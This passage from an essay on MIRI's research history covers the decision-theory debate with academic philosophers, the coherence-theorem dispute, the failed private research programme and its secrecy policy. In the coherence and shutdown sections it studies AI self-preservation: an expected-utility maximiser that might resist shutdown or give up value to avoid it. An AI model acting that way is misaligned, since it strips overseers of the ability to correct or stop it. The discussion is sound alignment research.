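Wei Dai, whose earlier work Yudkowsky and Soares cited, thought that the case did succeed against UDT if the simulation also sees a bomb. If the simulation sees no bomb, anyone who does see one knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and a UDT agent takes Right. But if the simulation sees one too, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person would then take Right, because the choice doesn't matter in the simulation and Left is fatal in reality. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the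 world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai considered this a problem for a theory of human decisions, but not for designing an AI, which doesn't need to be selfish.

MIRI's theorists could have predicted most of this. Yudkowsky and Soares had written in their own paper that an agent holding a blackmail letter should sometimes refuse to pay, even if it knows that the blackmailer made a mistake and that refusing will cost a million dollars. MacAskill's example made this consequence much more vivid, but FDT's defenders already accepted it. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) still defended FDT against his example.

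### When are two algorithms the same?

MacAskill's less famous objections did more damage to the theory. In one, a predictor knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and she predicts people's choices only by asking where they come from. She isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so an FDT agent would apparently treat the link between her prediction and its choice as a mere correlation and take both boxes. But the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

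Demski was largely sympathetic to this objection. He thought FDT agents might take both boxes more often than MIRI wanted, although he was not sure that taking one box was right when the predictor used such crude methods. He treated the problem as one that a future account of how choices and predictions depend on each other would have to solve.

MacAskill also asked what makes two physical objects run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator adds a minus sign to every answer that an ordinary calculator shows without one, and omits it from the rest. The two calculators run different algorithms if the minus sign has its usual meaning in that country, but the same algorithm if people there use it to mark positive numbers. Neither calculator differs physically between the two cases, so whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret the symbols. An FDT agent's choice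 could then depend on an arbitrary interpretation of the predictor's brain.

Demski called this a big challenge and agreed that a good theory would have to solve it. He thought rival theories would eventually face similar problems, since physical laws are mathematical and a computer program may be able to prove what it is about to do. That may be true, but a CDT agent doesn't need to solve this challenge before deciding what to do in Newcomb's problem.

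Some of MacAskill's objections failed. He objected that a tiny physical change in the predictor could suddenly change an FDT agent's choice. Demski replied that this is normal, because an agent switches options when one goes from being worth slightly less than the other to slightly more. MacAskill also argued that judging choices by earlier probabilities would make someone order an avocado sandwich after finding out that they prefer hummus. Demski answered that the best policy by those probabilities is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like.

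MacAskill and Schwarz both asked what it meant for FDT agents to "get more utility". MIRI wrote in *New paper* (2017), its announcement of a related paper, that FDT outperformed all earlier theories in every case the paper considered. But an agent looking at two full transparent boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often they find the boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares had limited their claim to "fair" problems and admitted that they couldn't define fairness formally. Demski agreed that "the FDT paper dropped the ball here". He suggested a single-player setting from game theory in which the claim has a precise meaning. This clarified what MIRI's theorists were claiming, although it doesn't cover the cases with impossible outputs that made FDT distinctive.

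### A paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*

Soares had more success with academic philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, his paper with the philosopher Ben Levinstein. The title comes from a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. Yudkowsky and Soares used the same story against CDT. Suppose Death can predict everything except a truly random coin, and someone sells the man such a coin for $1. It gives him a 50% chance of surviving, which is worth $500,000 if he values his life at $1,000,000. A CDT agent turns it down because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he acts as if one of the cities already gave him at least a 50% chance.

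Soares and Levinstein presented the paper at a workshop in Seattle in May 2017. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it, and noted that the journal had once come second in a vote on the quality of philosophy journals. The paper appeared in May 2020. So FDT was not too strange for academic philosophy, at least when one of its advocates worked with someone who knew the field.

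The one notable change to the abstract was the removal of the word "fatal". In 2017, Levinstein and Soares wrote that EDT and CDT "both face fatal counterexamples", and a draft for the journal kept this wording. The published version (Levinstein and Soares 2020) has "both face counterexamples". Nobody has published the referees' reports, so it isn't clear who asked for the change. Schwarz had made a similar complaint about the other paper, on the grounds that most supporters of CDT and EDT don't accept that the famous cases refute their theories. The abstract still describes an FDT agent as considering which output of its decision function would be best.

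Acceptance meant that the journal found the argument worth discussing, not that philosophers agreed with it. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) later named FDT among the theories that agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem. This is weak evidence of wider interest, because Levinstein also co-wrote the accepted paper.

The dispute continued in 2026. In June, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* described FDT as too vague to give real advice and very implausible where it did, and recommended MacAskill's and Schwarz's essays. A reader on LessWrong replied that many of the most accomplished philosophers now worked partly in industry, and that a significant share of them accepted some version of FDT. In July, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* proposed a new description of the whole approach. This is close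 to MacAskill's recommendation to separate the question of what kind of agent to be from the question of which act is rational.

### The theorems that did not exist

A philosopher also challenged a belief more widely held in AI safety than FDT. Many writers had argued that advanced AI would act as if it were maximising expected utility, consistently choosing whatever scored highest on average by some fixed measure of value. Otherwise, they said, it would adopt dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Yudkowsky had written of a large family of "coherence theorems" that supported this. The conclusion mattered because an expected utility maximiser could have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.

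Elliott Thornley wrote *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He checked the theorems that people cited to show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, and found that none of them shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms and doesn't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does involve them, but it assumes two of the four axioms.

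One of those axioms is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley described a third possibility, which he called a preferential gap. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

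The usual argument against gaps is that a trader could exploit them. Suppose you own the egg and an extra dollar. The trader offers the album for both, and you accept because you have no preference. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and you accept again, which leaves you with the egg but without the dollar. Thornley answered that you can avoid this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you turned down earlier. Under this rule you keep the album, because you like the egg alone less than the egg and the dollar you gave up. He argued that an agent who knows in advance which trades are coming can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences.

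Thornley admitted that he was not describing a settled view among philosophers. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, defends such arguments for completeness and other axioms. But Gustafsson wanted to show that rationality requires satisfying the axioms, whereas writers on AI needed to show that advanced systems would actually satisfy them.

The replies on LessWrong and related forums were mixed. One commenter claimed to have a counterexample to Thornley's title, in which someone exploits an agent with gaps in its preferences by swapping the options whenever it has no preference. Thornley had already answered this argument, and another reader pointed out that an agent that doesn't want to lose money can refuse the swap. Other readers objected to his definition of "coherence theorem". They used the term for any result of the form "if you avoid this kind of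 mistake, you have this property", and many such theorems exist. Thornley replied that these theorems didn't support the conclusion about AI that people had drawn from them.

A better reply was that an agent following Thornley's rule remembers every option it has turned down, and will eventually have faced most of the choices it is likely to meet. By then, its behaviour may look just like that of an agent with complete preferences. The rule shows that gaps in an agent's preferences don't have to leave it worse off, but not that the gaps will keep affecting its behaviour.

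Some later work was more careful about its assumptions. John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) presents a theorem for a small world in which each action fully determines what happens next and the agent cares only about the state at a chosen final time. The theorem is much narrower than the family of theorems earlier writers had described, but readers can check exactly what it assumes.

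People in AI safety could have found Thornley's objection without him. He wrote that anyone could spot the error by looking up the cited theorems, yet it seemed to have gone uncorrected for more than a decade. During that time, Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a version of the argument against Rohin Shah, who doubted that coherent agents would have to pursue goals in a worrying way. Grace and Shah disagreed about what followed from the arguments, whereas Thornley questioned whether the theorems existed.

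### A use for incomplete preferences

Thornley cared about the missing theorem because it bore on how to design a useful agent that would let people shut it down. MIRI had studied this problem in 2015 without finding a satisfactory design. Thornley argued that MIRI failed because it considered only agents with complete preferences.

Thornley pointed out that if an agent has complete preferences and prefers one plan to another, it can't be neutral about shutdown under both plans. Suppose the agent can carry out plan A, worth 10 by its own measure, or plan A+, worth 11. It needs to prefer A+ to do its job well. Because its preferences are complete, shutdown also has a value. If shutdown is worth 10, the agent is indifferent between shutdown and A, but will give up almost 1 unit to avoid shutdown when it expects A+. If shutdown is worth 11, the agent is indifferent between shutdown and A+, but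 has a reason to get itself shut down when it expects only A.

An agent with preferential gaps can prefer A+ to A but have no preference between shutdown and either plan, just as an extra dollar didn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. It would then work hard at its task without giving anything up to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Thornley went on to propose a design based on this idea. The worry about memory applies here too. If the agent has already turned down A+, then under Thornley's rule it must avoid A afterwards, even when the alternative is shutdown, so it would no longer be neutral. One critic still considered coherence arguments a reason to be sceptical of such designs, but thought researchers should examine the proposal directly instead of arguing about theorems.

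This is the clearest case of outside criticism producing something new for alignment theory. A philosopher reopened a problem that MIRI had failed to solve by questioning an assumption that MIRI had treated as unavoidable.

### Did MIRI ask a different question?

The exchanges over FDT partly support Shlegeris's suggestion that MIRI gained little from academic decision theorists because the two groups asked different questions. Schwarz distinguished between the rational choice in a given situation and the rule an engineer should build into an agent to help it do well over its lifetime. He was asking about the rational choice, while MIRI was mostly interested in the rule to build in. MacAskill likewise thought FDT was "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT.

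But Yudkowsky and Soares had presented FDT as a rival to those theories and suggested that it "may be the correct normative theory of rational choice". The objection that they were mixing two questions came mainly from their critics, and it was useful even to readers who cared only about AI.

The philosophers also addressed the engineer's question. MacAskill argued that the best procedure to program into an AI would depend on the AI's environment and computing power, and would be far messier than any of the three theories. Schwarz suggested building CDT agents that care about others. In his example, two clones each serve 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10. A selfish CDT agent confesses, but one that cares equally about both sentences compares the totals. If the other clone stays silent, the total is 2 years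 if the agent stays silent and 10 if it confesses. If the other clone confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is never worse, so the agent can cooperate without FDT. A defender of FDT objected that this mixes up an agent's goals with its strategy, but an engineer might accept the mix-up if the agent behaved well.

MIRI also drew more on academic philosophy than Shlegeris's remark suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares took most of their test cases from philosophers and adapted their equations from Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect. They could get all of this from published work. Personal contact with philosophers gave them less, and mostly changed how MIRI's theorists explained and defended FDT. The theorists kept its central idea, and they had already identified its largest gap themselves.

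MIRI's October 2019 newsletter mentioned MacAskill's essay, and MacAskill credited Demski's comments on his draft, so MIRI did not ignore its critics. A private group could arrange similar exchanges in confidence, but it would be much less likely to get a correction like Thornley's. He checked a claim that people in the field had repeated for about fifteen years, and a group usually asks referees to check its new results, not the beliefs its members already share.

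## What did the private research programme produce?

Thornley could check the coherence theorems because people in AI safety had cited them in public. Outsiders could not check the research programme that MIRI began in 2017. MIRI worked on it for almost four years and then reported that it had largely failed. Outsiders know about it only from MIRI's annual updates, which leave out the technical work, and from the recollections of people who were there.

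### An alternative to gradient descent

A neural network trained by gradient descent may work very well even though nobody designed its inner workings or can easily read them. MIRI expected advanced AI built this way to be too opaque to align, so it looked for a different general method of optimisation, one that people could understand from the start. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to study some of the deeper alignment problems in software.

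The researchers hoped, among other things, to better understand how to limit the amount of optimisation inside an optimiser without leaving a loophole. For instance, a simple limit on how long a program may search could fail if the program can write a second program to do the searching.

The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language whose programs look much like mathematical definitions. It often thought about this code in terms of type theory, the study of rules for which kinds of data can go where. Haskell's compiler uses such rules to reject many faulty programs before they run. In late 2018 MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, who contributed ideas to the engineering projects and helped recruit.

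With the new programme, MIRI also believed it could turn the work of good engineers from many backgrounds into progress. Previously, it had known how to speed up its research only with an unusual type of mathematician. Benya Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the programme around 2015, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would work out. In 2018, MIRI wrote that none of its researchers expected the work "to die soon".

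### Staff and money

MIRI set out at the end of 2017 to hire about ten researchers in two years, and came close. In its December 2019 fundraiser, MIRI (2019) reported a net gain of eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020. That would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. Its spending grew even faster:

| Year | MIRI's total budget or spending | Research staff at year's end |
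|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | $2.1 million (budget) | about 11 |
| 2018 | just over $3.75 million | about 14 |
| 2019 | about $6 million | about 19 |
| 2020 | slightly over $7.4 million | no figure published |

The staff figures for 2017 and 2018 are based on the number of people MIRI hired. The spending totals cover everything MIRI did, including agent foundations research, recruitment and new offices. MIRI did not publish the private programme's share. The 2020 total also includes the cost of moving staff to more rural areas during the pandemic.

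Given these figures, a shortage of money or people is unlikely to explain the failure. MIRI had expected secrecy to make both harder to find, but it found recruits through its workshops for computer scientists, and its donors kept giving. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and did not hold its usual winter fundraiser. Donors could not see the research they were paying for, though, so their support is weak evidence that it was going well.

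### From steady progress to failure

In its review of 2018, the first annual assessment of the programme, MIRI called progress on the new directions "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations. It also admitted that the work was going significantly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

A year later, Soares still reported steady progress and felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would usually stare at an obstacle for hours, realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away understanding it better. As an example of what felt like progress, he described noticing that order theory, the mathematics of rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. But he was disappointed. He had spent more time than he expected improving his own concepts, and had hoped for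 more exciting results by then. He expected to see some "reasonably soon".

The programme did not produce the hoped-for results. In December 2020, MIRI published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work (MIRI, 2020). Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme, and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI told its newsletter readers that it was scaling back the research and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

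This record supports MIRI in one respect, because it shows that the group's leaders were able to recognise failure on their own. MIRI told its donors that its largest project had failed when no outside reviewer required it to, even though a private group can be tempted to keep announcing progress that nobody can check.

They were slower to recognise it because they relied on a poor measure of progress, which was feeling less confused. That is a reasonable sign of progress, but people can also feel less confused as they become more fluent in an unproductive framework. Soares had a better measure available in 2019, concrete results, and these were already lacking. He gave more weight to his sense that the work was on a productive track, and MIRI planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

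An outsider could have helped track MIRI's progress without learning any dangerous details. In 2018 MIRI wrote that many of its staff had long-term models of which short-term achievements would indicate progress. It could have given someone it trusted a dated list of these achievements and asked that person each year which ones it had reached. In December 2019, a reviewer would at least have asked what "reasonably soon" meant.

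### Three possible causes

Soares did not know whether the project had failed because he and his colleagues carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory behind it was wrong. If the execution was poor, a better team could retry the project. If the problem was too hard, the same team might succeed with more time, but if the theory was wrong, even a better team with more time would fail.

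Outside scrutiny would have had the best chance of catching a flaw in the theory. A specialist in optimisation or programming languages might have known of an earlier attempt that failed for the same reason, or found a simple case that the theory couldn't handle. Such help was possible, since a referee in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review found gaps in a proof, which three MIRI authors had missed. But in the private programme, MIRI's researchers were still looking for basic concepts, and a reviewer has much less to check in a half-formed idea than in a theorem. MIRI would probably have needed outsiders willing to discuss the ideas for weeks.

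Poor execution is easier to review. Experienced engineers could have checked whether the team was building the right software in the right order, and whether delays came from the research or from the tools. They could have done much of this from the project's plans and schedule, without being able to judge the theory. Slow software development was already a problem in 2018, which was a natural time to ask for such a review.

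Reviewers could not have made the problem easier if it was too hard, but people who had tried to replace established methods elsewhere might have given MIRI a more realistic estimate of how long the work would take. Such an estimate could have mattered a great deal, since part of Soares's stated reason for stopping was that the programme was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive.

Open Philanthropy's advisers gave MIRI a similar warning in 2016, before the private programme began. They doubted that MIRI's older agenda would help if deep learning soon led to transformative AI, and that doubt applied at least as strongly to a plan to build foundations that did not rely on gradient descent. MIRI knew about the risk and chose to take it, so more outside criticism on this point might have changed little unless it had come with a forecast that MIRI's leaders trusted more than their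 own.

A review would have been cheap compared with the programme. Three experts charging $20,000 each to examine it at the end of 2019 would have cost $60,000, or 1% of what MIRI spent that year. If half of the $7.4 million MIRI spent in 2020 went to the programme, and the review had a 5% chance of ending it a year earlier, the expected saving would have been 0.05 × $3.7 million, or $185,000. The fee, the programme's share of spending and the 5% are illustrative. The calculation also leaves out the risk of a leak, which would have been MIRI's main concern, and the researchers' time saved, which MIRI might have valued more than the money.

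MIRI's updates do not describe the system it was trying to build or the obstacle that stopped it, so outsiders still can't tell which of the three explanations is right. Its leaders had a reason to stay quiet, since many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope that the underlying theory could be rescued. But another group with a similar idea can't find out that MIRI already tried it.

### What MIRI published in the same years

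MIRI also kept most of its agent foundations work private by default, but it published some, and warned that these pieces did not represent its research as a whole.

*Embedded Agency*, the series by Garrabrant and Demski that begins with *Embedded Agents*, presented MIRI's old agenda as several views of one unsolved problem, how to describe good reasoning and decision-making for an agent that is part of its environment. It divided the subject into decision theory, world-models, delegation to other agents such as a more capable successor, and keeping an agent's own parts from working against one another. Garrabrant and Demski expanded the series in 2020. The Google team that studied self-predicting agents in 2025 worked on the same problem but drew most clearly on an older MIRI idea, reflective oracles.

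Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* (2020) describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary around it. A frame is like a table whose rows are the agent's options, whose columns are the environment's, and whose cells are the worlds that result. The same situation can have several tables. One might treat a company as the agent, and another might treat a single employee as the agent and the rest of the company as part of the environment. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, wrote an overview of the framework within months, so at least one researcher outside MIRI had studied it closely, though writing an overview is not the same as building on the idea.

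Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for an agent whose hypotheses may not include the true description of its environment. A hypothesis can give an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and the agent prepares for the worst case in that range. Suppose the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%, and the agent loses 3 points by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting wet. Without an umbrella, it loses 2 points on average if the chance of rain is 20% and 6 if it is 60%. The worst case of 6 is more than 3, so the agent takes the umbrella. Infra-Bayesianism became part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which still had about three full-time researchers in Arb Research's 2025 survey, but the idea has lasted mostly among people close to Kosoy.

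A fourth publication, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), seems to have drawn the most response. It considers what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal differs from the one its designers trained it for. Evan Hubinger was a research intern at MIRI when he worked on it, Garrabrant was on the staff, and the other three authors were outside collaborators. By the end of 2019 MIRI was "extremely happy" with the conversations and research that other people had produced in response. The paper also clarified MIRI's own thinking and influenced part of *Embedded Agency*. MIRI had found this sort of exchange rare with its earlier papers, and this one was written with outsiders on a subject close to machine learning.

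MIRI also kept up its practice of grading its own predictions for one more year. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, scored 2018 on a scale where 1 means limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest:

| Area of public research, 2018 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
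| Other | 2 | 2 |

No research area beat its prediction, and three fell short. These scores are a poor guide to how the research was going, because they cover only what MIRI published, and MIRI kept more of its work private that year than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI decided not to register predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose. Secrecy ended one of the few checks on MIRI's progress that outsiders could follow. MIRI could have continued the exercise internally and published only the scores.

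### Why the comparison is weak

Different people did MIRI's public and private research, so secrecy may not explain why the public work appears to have gone better. Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein supplied the ideas for the private programme, and a growing team of engineers helped to develop them. Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy produced most of the notable public work, and they might have done equally well in private. MIRI gave its more mathematical researchers a lot of freedom to follow their own judgement, so the two groups also differed in how they chose problems.

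They also had different aims. The private programme was meant to produce a practical basis for building AI that people could align, and Soares could say it had failed because it came nowhere near that. Cartesian frames offer a new way to think about agents. Such a framework can prove unhelpful, but it can hardly fail so visibly. Judged in 2020 by whether they had made advanced AI safe, infra-Bayesianism and *Embedded Agency* would have failed too.

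Selective publication also distorts the comparison. MIRI chose what to release, so outsiders see the best of its public work but only the overall verdict on its private work. The private programme may have produced useful concepts. For example, Soares found his solution to the original tiling problem while working mostly on the new research. MIRI still described the paper on it as forthcoming in its review of 2018, but did not list it among its main publications in either of the next two years' updates.

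Other people can still correct, extend or reject Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, whatever happens to MIRI, but they can't do this with the private programme, even if its research was better. A failed idea may also save others time, but usually only if it is published.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Private research can still get a lot of scrutiny if a group's own members examine it freely. MIRI apparently restricted this too, at least for a time. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor recalls that researchers were not supposed to ask one another about their projects. That recollection led to a long argument about what the rule had been and whether it made sense.

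Soares remembered the policy's origin differently. As he recalled, several researchers wanted to do some closed research and kept debating how much should be private. They agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and direction secret, but were less sure about its list of members, because if some projects revealed theirs, people could start to guess who was on the others. By his account, he wanted to offer a way out of a tiresome discussion and get everyone back to research, so he said something like "come to me if you're having trouble". Taylor replied that the idea may well have come from other researchers, but that she had heard the policy at a meeting as an instruction from above. She had complained about it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. She also acknowledged that not everyone remembered such a policy.

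Soares believed Taylor was honestly reporting what she remembered, but thought she had misunderstood several of their conversations. Memories of a meeting four years earlier can't settle who is right. Soares and Taylor agree that membership of a project could be secret, and that researchers could turn to Soares when the secrecy got in their way. They disagree about whether researchers were free to ignore the arrangement.

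Others argued about whether any such rule was sensible. One critic found it absurd to hide work from colleagues who, by MIRI's own standards, understood the dangers of AI better than almost anyone. The critic argued that if MIRI wanted these people to have an advantage over the rest of the world, it should have let them talk to each other without asking an executive's permission. A defender answered that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell even trusted staff only what they need to know, because everyone has a small chance of letting a secret slip and this practice limits how much one slip can reveal. Another participant thought many MIRI researchers had found it easier to say nothing than to keep track of what they could say.

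Taylor had a good answer to the comparison with intelligence work. The rule hid only whether someone was on a secret project, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive an AI technique from knowing that. MIRI could have protected the content of the research just as well by letting people say "I'm working on something I can't discuss".

Need-to-know rules also work only if someone can tell who needs to know. This is often possible when people are carrying out a plan, but much harder in early theoretical research, where a useful idea may come from someone working on an apparently unrelated problem. In 2018 MIRI reported being excited by links between strands of research that had at first looked unrelated, and Soares's order theory example from 2019 is similar. With 11 researchers there are 55 possible pairs, and an executive who matches people by project has to guess which pairs would have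 something useful to tell each other. The executive is likely to miss the pairs that nobody would expect.

Taylor argued more broadly in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021) that researchers and donors could not judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information they needed was itself secret. She also thought that MIRI put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace. Some readers reacted with hostility, objecting that the essay presented her inferences as facts, and Soares thought many of its claims were rooted in truth but strangely distorted. Her point about judging secrecy doesn't depend on those disputes. Under the arrangement she described, only the people at the top, who had also proposed the research, could weigh a secret's benefits against its drawbacks.

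It is unclear how much this contributed to the programme's failure. Taylor left MIRI in 2017 and could not say how colleagues shared their work after that. Soares's 2019 report describes him and other researchers puzzling over the same obstacles together, so people in the programme did not work entirely alone. Outsiders may still have known little about the programme.

MIRI's experience during the pandemic suggests that closer contact helped. Many of its researchers spent 2020 living and working together in small groups in the countryside. They got feedback faster, ran more experiments on the most important questions, and changed direction more often. MIRI said the biggest change of direction was moving away from the private programme. Soares had already been disappointed a year earlier, so he might have given up on it anyway. But MIRI credited the new arrangement with better research, and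 the arrangement let colleagues talk to each other more.

### A different mission

After 2020, MIRI did not find another research programme that it considered equally promising. It continued to support agent foundations and what remained of the private work on a smaller scale, while its leaders looked for new plans and debated AI risk with other researchers. MIRI changed its priorities in 2023, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

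The failed programme was only part of the reason MIRI moved away from alignment research. MIRI was also pessimistic about almost every alignment proposal it had seen, including those from other groups. And it had been surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took the risk of extinction after ChatGPT's release. In May 2024, it again ranked policy, communications and technical research on AI governance above technical alignment research (MIRI, 2024). By the end of that year, it was doing much less alignment research than before.

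One MIRI staff member published a dissent from the change, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run. This person wanted MIRI to use its background in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards, and thought solid technical arguments would persuade regulators and AI companies more than appeals to the public would.

The change of mission also undermined part of the original case for secrecy. In 2018, MIRI had expected to keep refining its private ideas until they were clear enough to explain, as Maxwell had done with Faraday's, but that required someone to continue the work. When MIRI turned to policy, anyone could build on logical induction from the published paper, but only people who had been inside the private programme could develop its ideas further, and some of them had already left.

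## Does isolation help or harm small research groups in other sciences?

The failure of MIRI's programme can't show that isolation harms early research, because most ambitious programmes fail anyway. MIRI believed that the history of science favoured isolation, writing in its 2018 update that solitary or geographically isolated people had often done the early work in a science. Philosophers have modelled when isolation should help, and MIRI's claim can be tested against several episodes in the history of science and two large studies.

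### The argument for working alone

MIRI's main explanation was that someone developing a new way to divide up a subject has to keep translating it into terms that colleagues already use, while a person working alone can skip the translation and let the new ideas develop slowly. MIRI also thought privacy helped people focus. At the closed retreats, its researchers had noticed how much they normally worried about other people's reactions. Many startup founders had described a similar benefit from "stealth mode", in which a company hides what it is making. But MIRI did not consider the extra focus alone a major reason for secrecy.

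It also expected that some confusions could be resolved only after others, so a large community might not get through them much faster than a small one. If a problem takes ten one-year steps, each depending on the one before, a hundred people still need ten years.

The historical claim is hard to assess because MIRI didn't count cases. Until the nineteenth century, most people who did science worked alone or in small circles, so they would have made most early discoveries even if isolation had slowed them down. Solitary researchers also weren't necessarily secretive. Faraday, MIRI's main example, lectured and published throughout his career. The comparison with startups has a different weakness. A company in stealth mode eventually launches its product and finds out whether anyone wants it, but a theory of agents has no equivalent test.

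MIRI wanted its researchers to keep reading what others published while publishing little themselves. It wrote that contact with an active practical field tends to prompt ideas, and counted the boom in deep learning among the reasons 2018 was a good time for its research.

### How talking can mislead a group

The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives a precise argument for less communication in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In his example, four medical researchers can work on an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, or a new one that may be better or worse. Each works on the treatment they think is probably better, and only work on the new one produces information about it.

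Suppose the new treatment is better. Only C and D think so at first, so only they test it. Each trial has a 40% chance of an unfavourable result, and that chance would be 60% if the treatment were worse. An unfavourable result therefore multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Both trials are unfavourable 16% of the time.

| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
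|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% (no trial) |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% (no trial) |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If the four share everything, one unlucky round puts all of them below 50%. They all go back to the old treatment and nobody tests the new one again, so the mistake is permanent. If D sees only her own result, she stays at about 56% and runs another trial.

We can roughly estimate the size of this effect from the same numbers if we assume that every later trial also has a 60% chance of being favourable. The chance that unfavourable results ever outnumber favourable ones by *k* is then (0.4/0.6)ᵏ. D gives up when she is two results behind, and C when he is one behind. If everyone shares results, the group abandons the treatment once the pooled results are two behind. The probability of that is 4/9, so the group keeps the treatment about 56% of the time.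 If C and D work separately, the chance that both give up is 2/3 × 4/9, or about 30%, so at least one of them keeps the treatment about 70% of the time.

The gain is real, but the others benefit only if the researcher who kept going eventually tells them. Zollman's simulations allowed for this by arranging small groups either in a ring, where each person saw the results of two neighbours, or in a complete network, where everyone saw everyone's results. Across 10,000 runs of each arrangement, groups in the ring reached the truth more often but took much longer. He also tried every possible network of three to six people. Four of the five most reliable networks had just enough links to connect the whole group, so nobody in them was completely cut off.

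In a second paper, published in 2010, Zollman found that strong initial opinions can also stop researchers from abandoning a good theory after a few bad results. But when he combined strong opinions with sparse communication, researchers kept disagreeing instead of settling on the better theory. MIRI had something like this combination, since its leaders held firm views about which research mattered and shared little with people who disagreed.

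### How narrow the conditions are

The advantage of sparse communication depends heavily on the numbers Zollman chose. He gave the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many other settings. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 observations per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

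Larger groups also had less to gain from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977, almost 100 times as long to avoid an error that happened in less than 1% of runs.

Sparse communication helps in these models only when the group is small, it collects little evidence at a time, and the rival theories are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out that it would be odd to tell people to ignore good evidence under these conditions. They preferred other remedies, such as having some researchers keep exploring a theory that looks less promising, or requiring more evidence before the group drops it. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared reducing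 communication with four other ways to stop a group from settling on a bad theory too early, and found that gains in accuracy often required a lot of resources.

Zollman (2025) agreed in a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, that the benefit depends on how hard the problem is. He also cited laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions to a puzzle sometimes did better when members saw less of one another's attempts. So the effect also appears outside simulations, though a laboratory puzzle is very different from a research field.

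Harm from too much communication between researchers is harder to find in the history of science. Zollman (2010) used stomach ulcers as his example. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. According to the usual story, doctors believed him and dropped the correct theory, that bacteria cause ulcers, for about 30 years. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's paper. Words containing "acid" appeared an average of 14.58 times per article, and words containing "bacter" only 0.41 times. Researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published, so his influence can't explain why they dropped it. Radomski and colleagues thought that other historical examples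 of such harm would be hard to find.

### Research without trials

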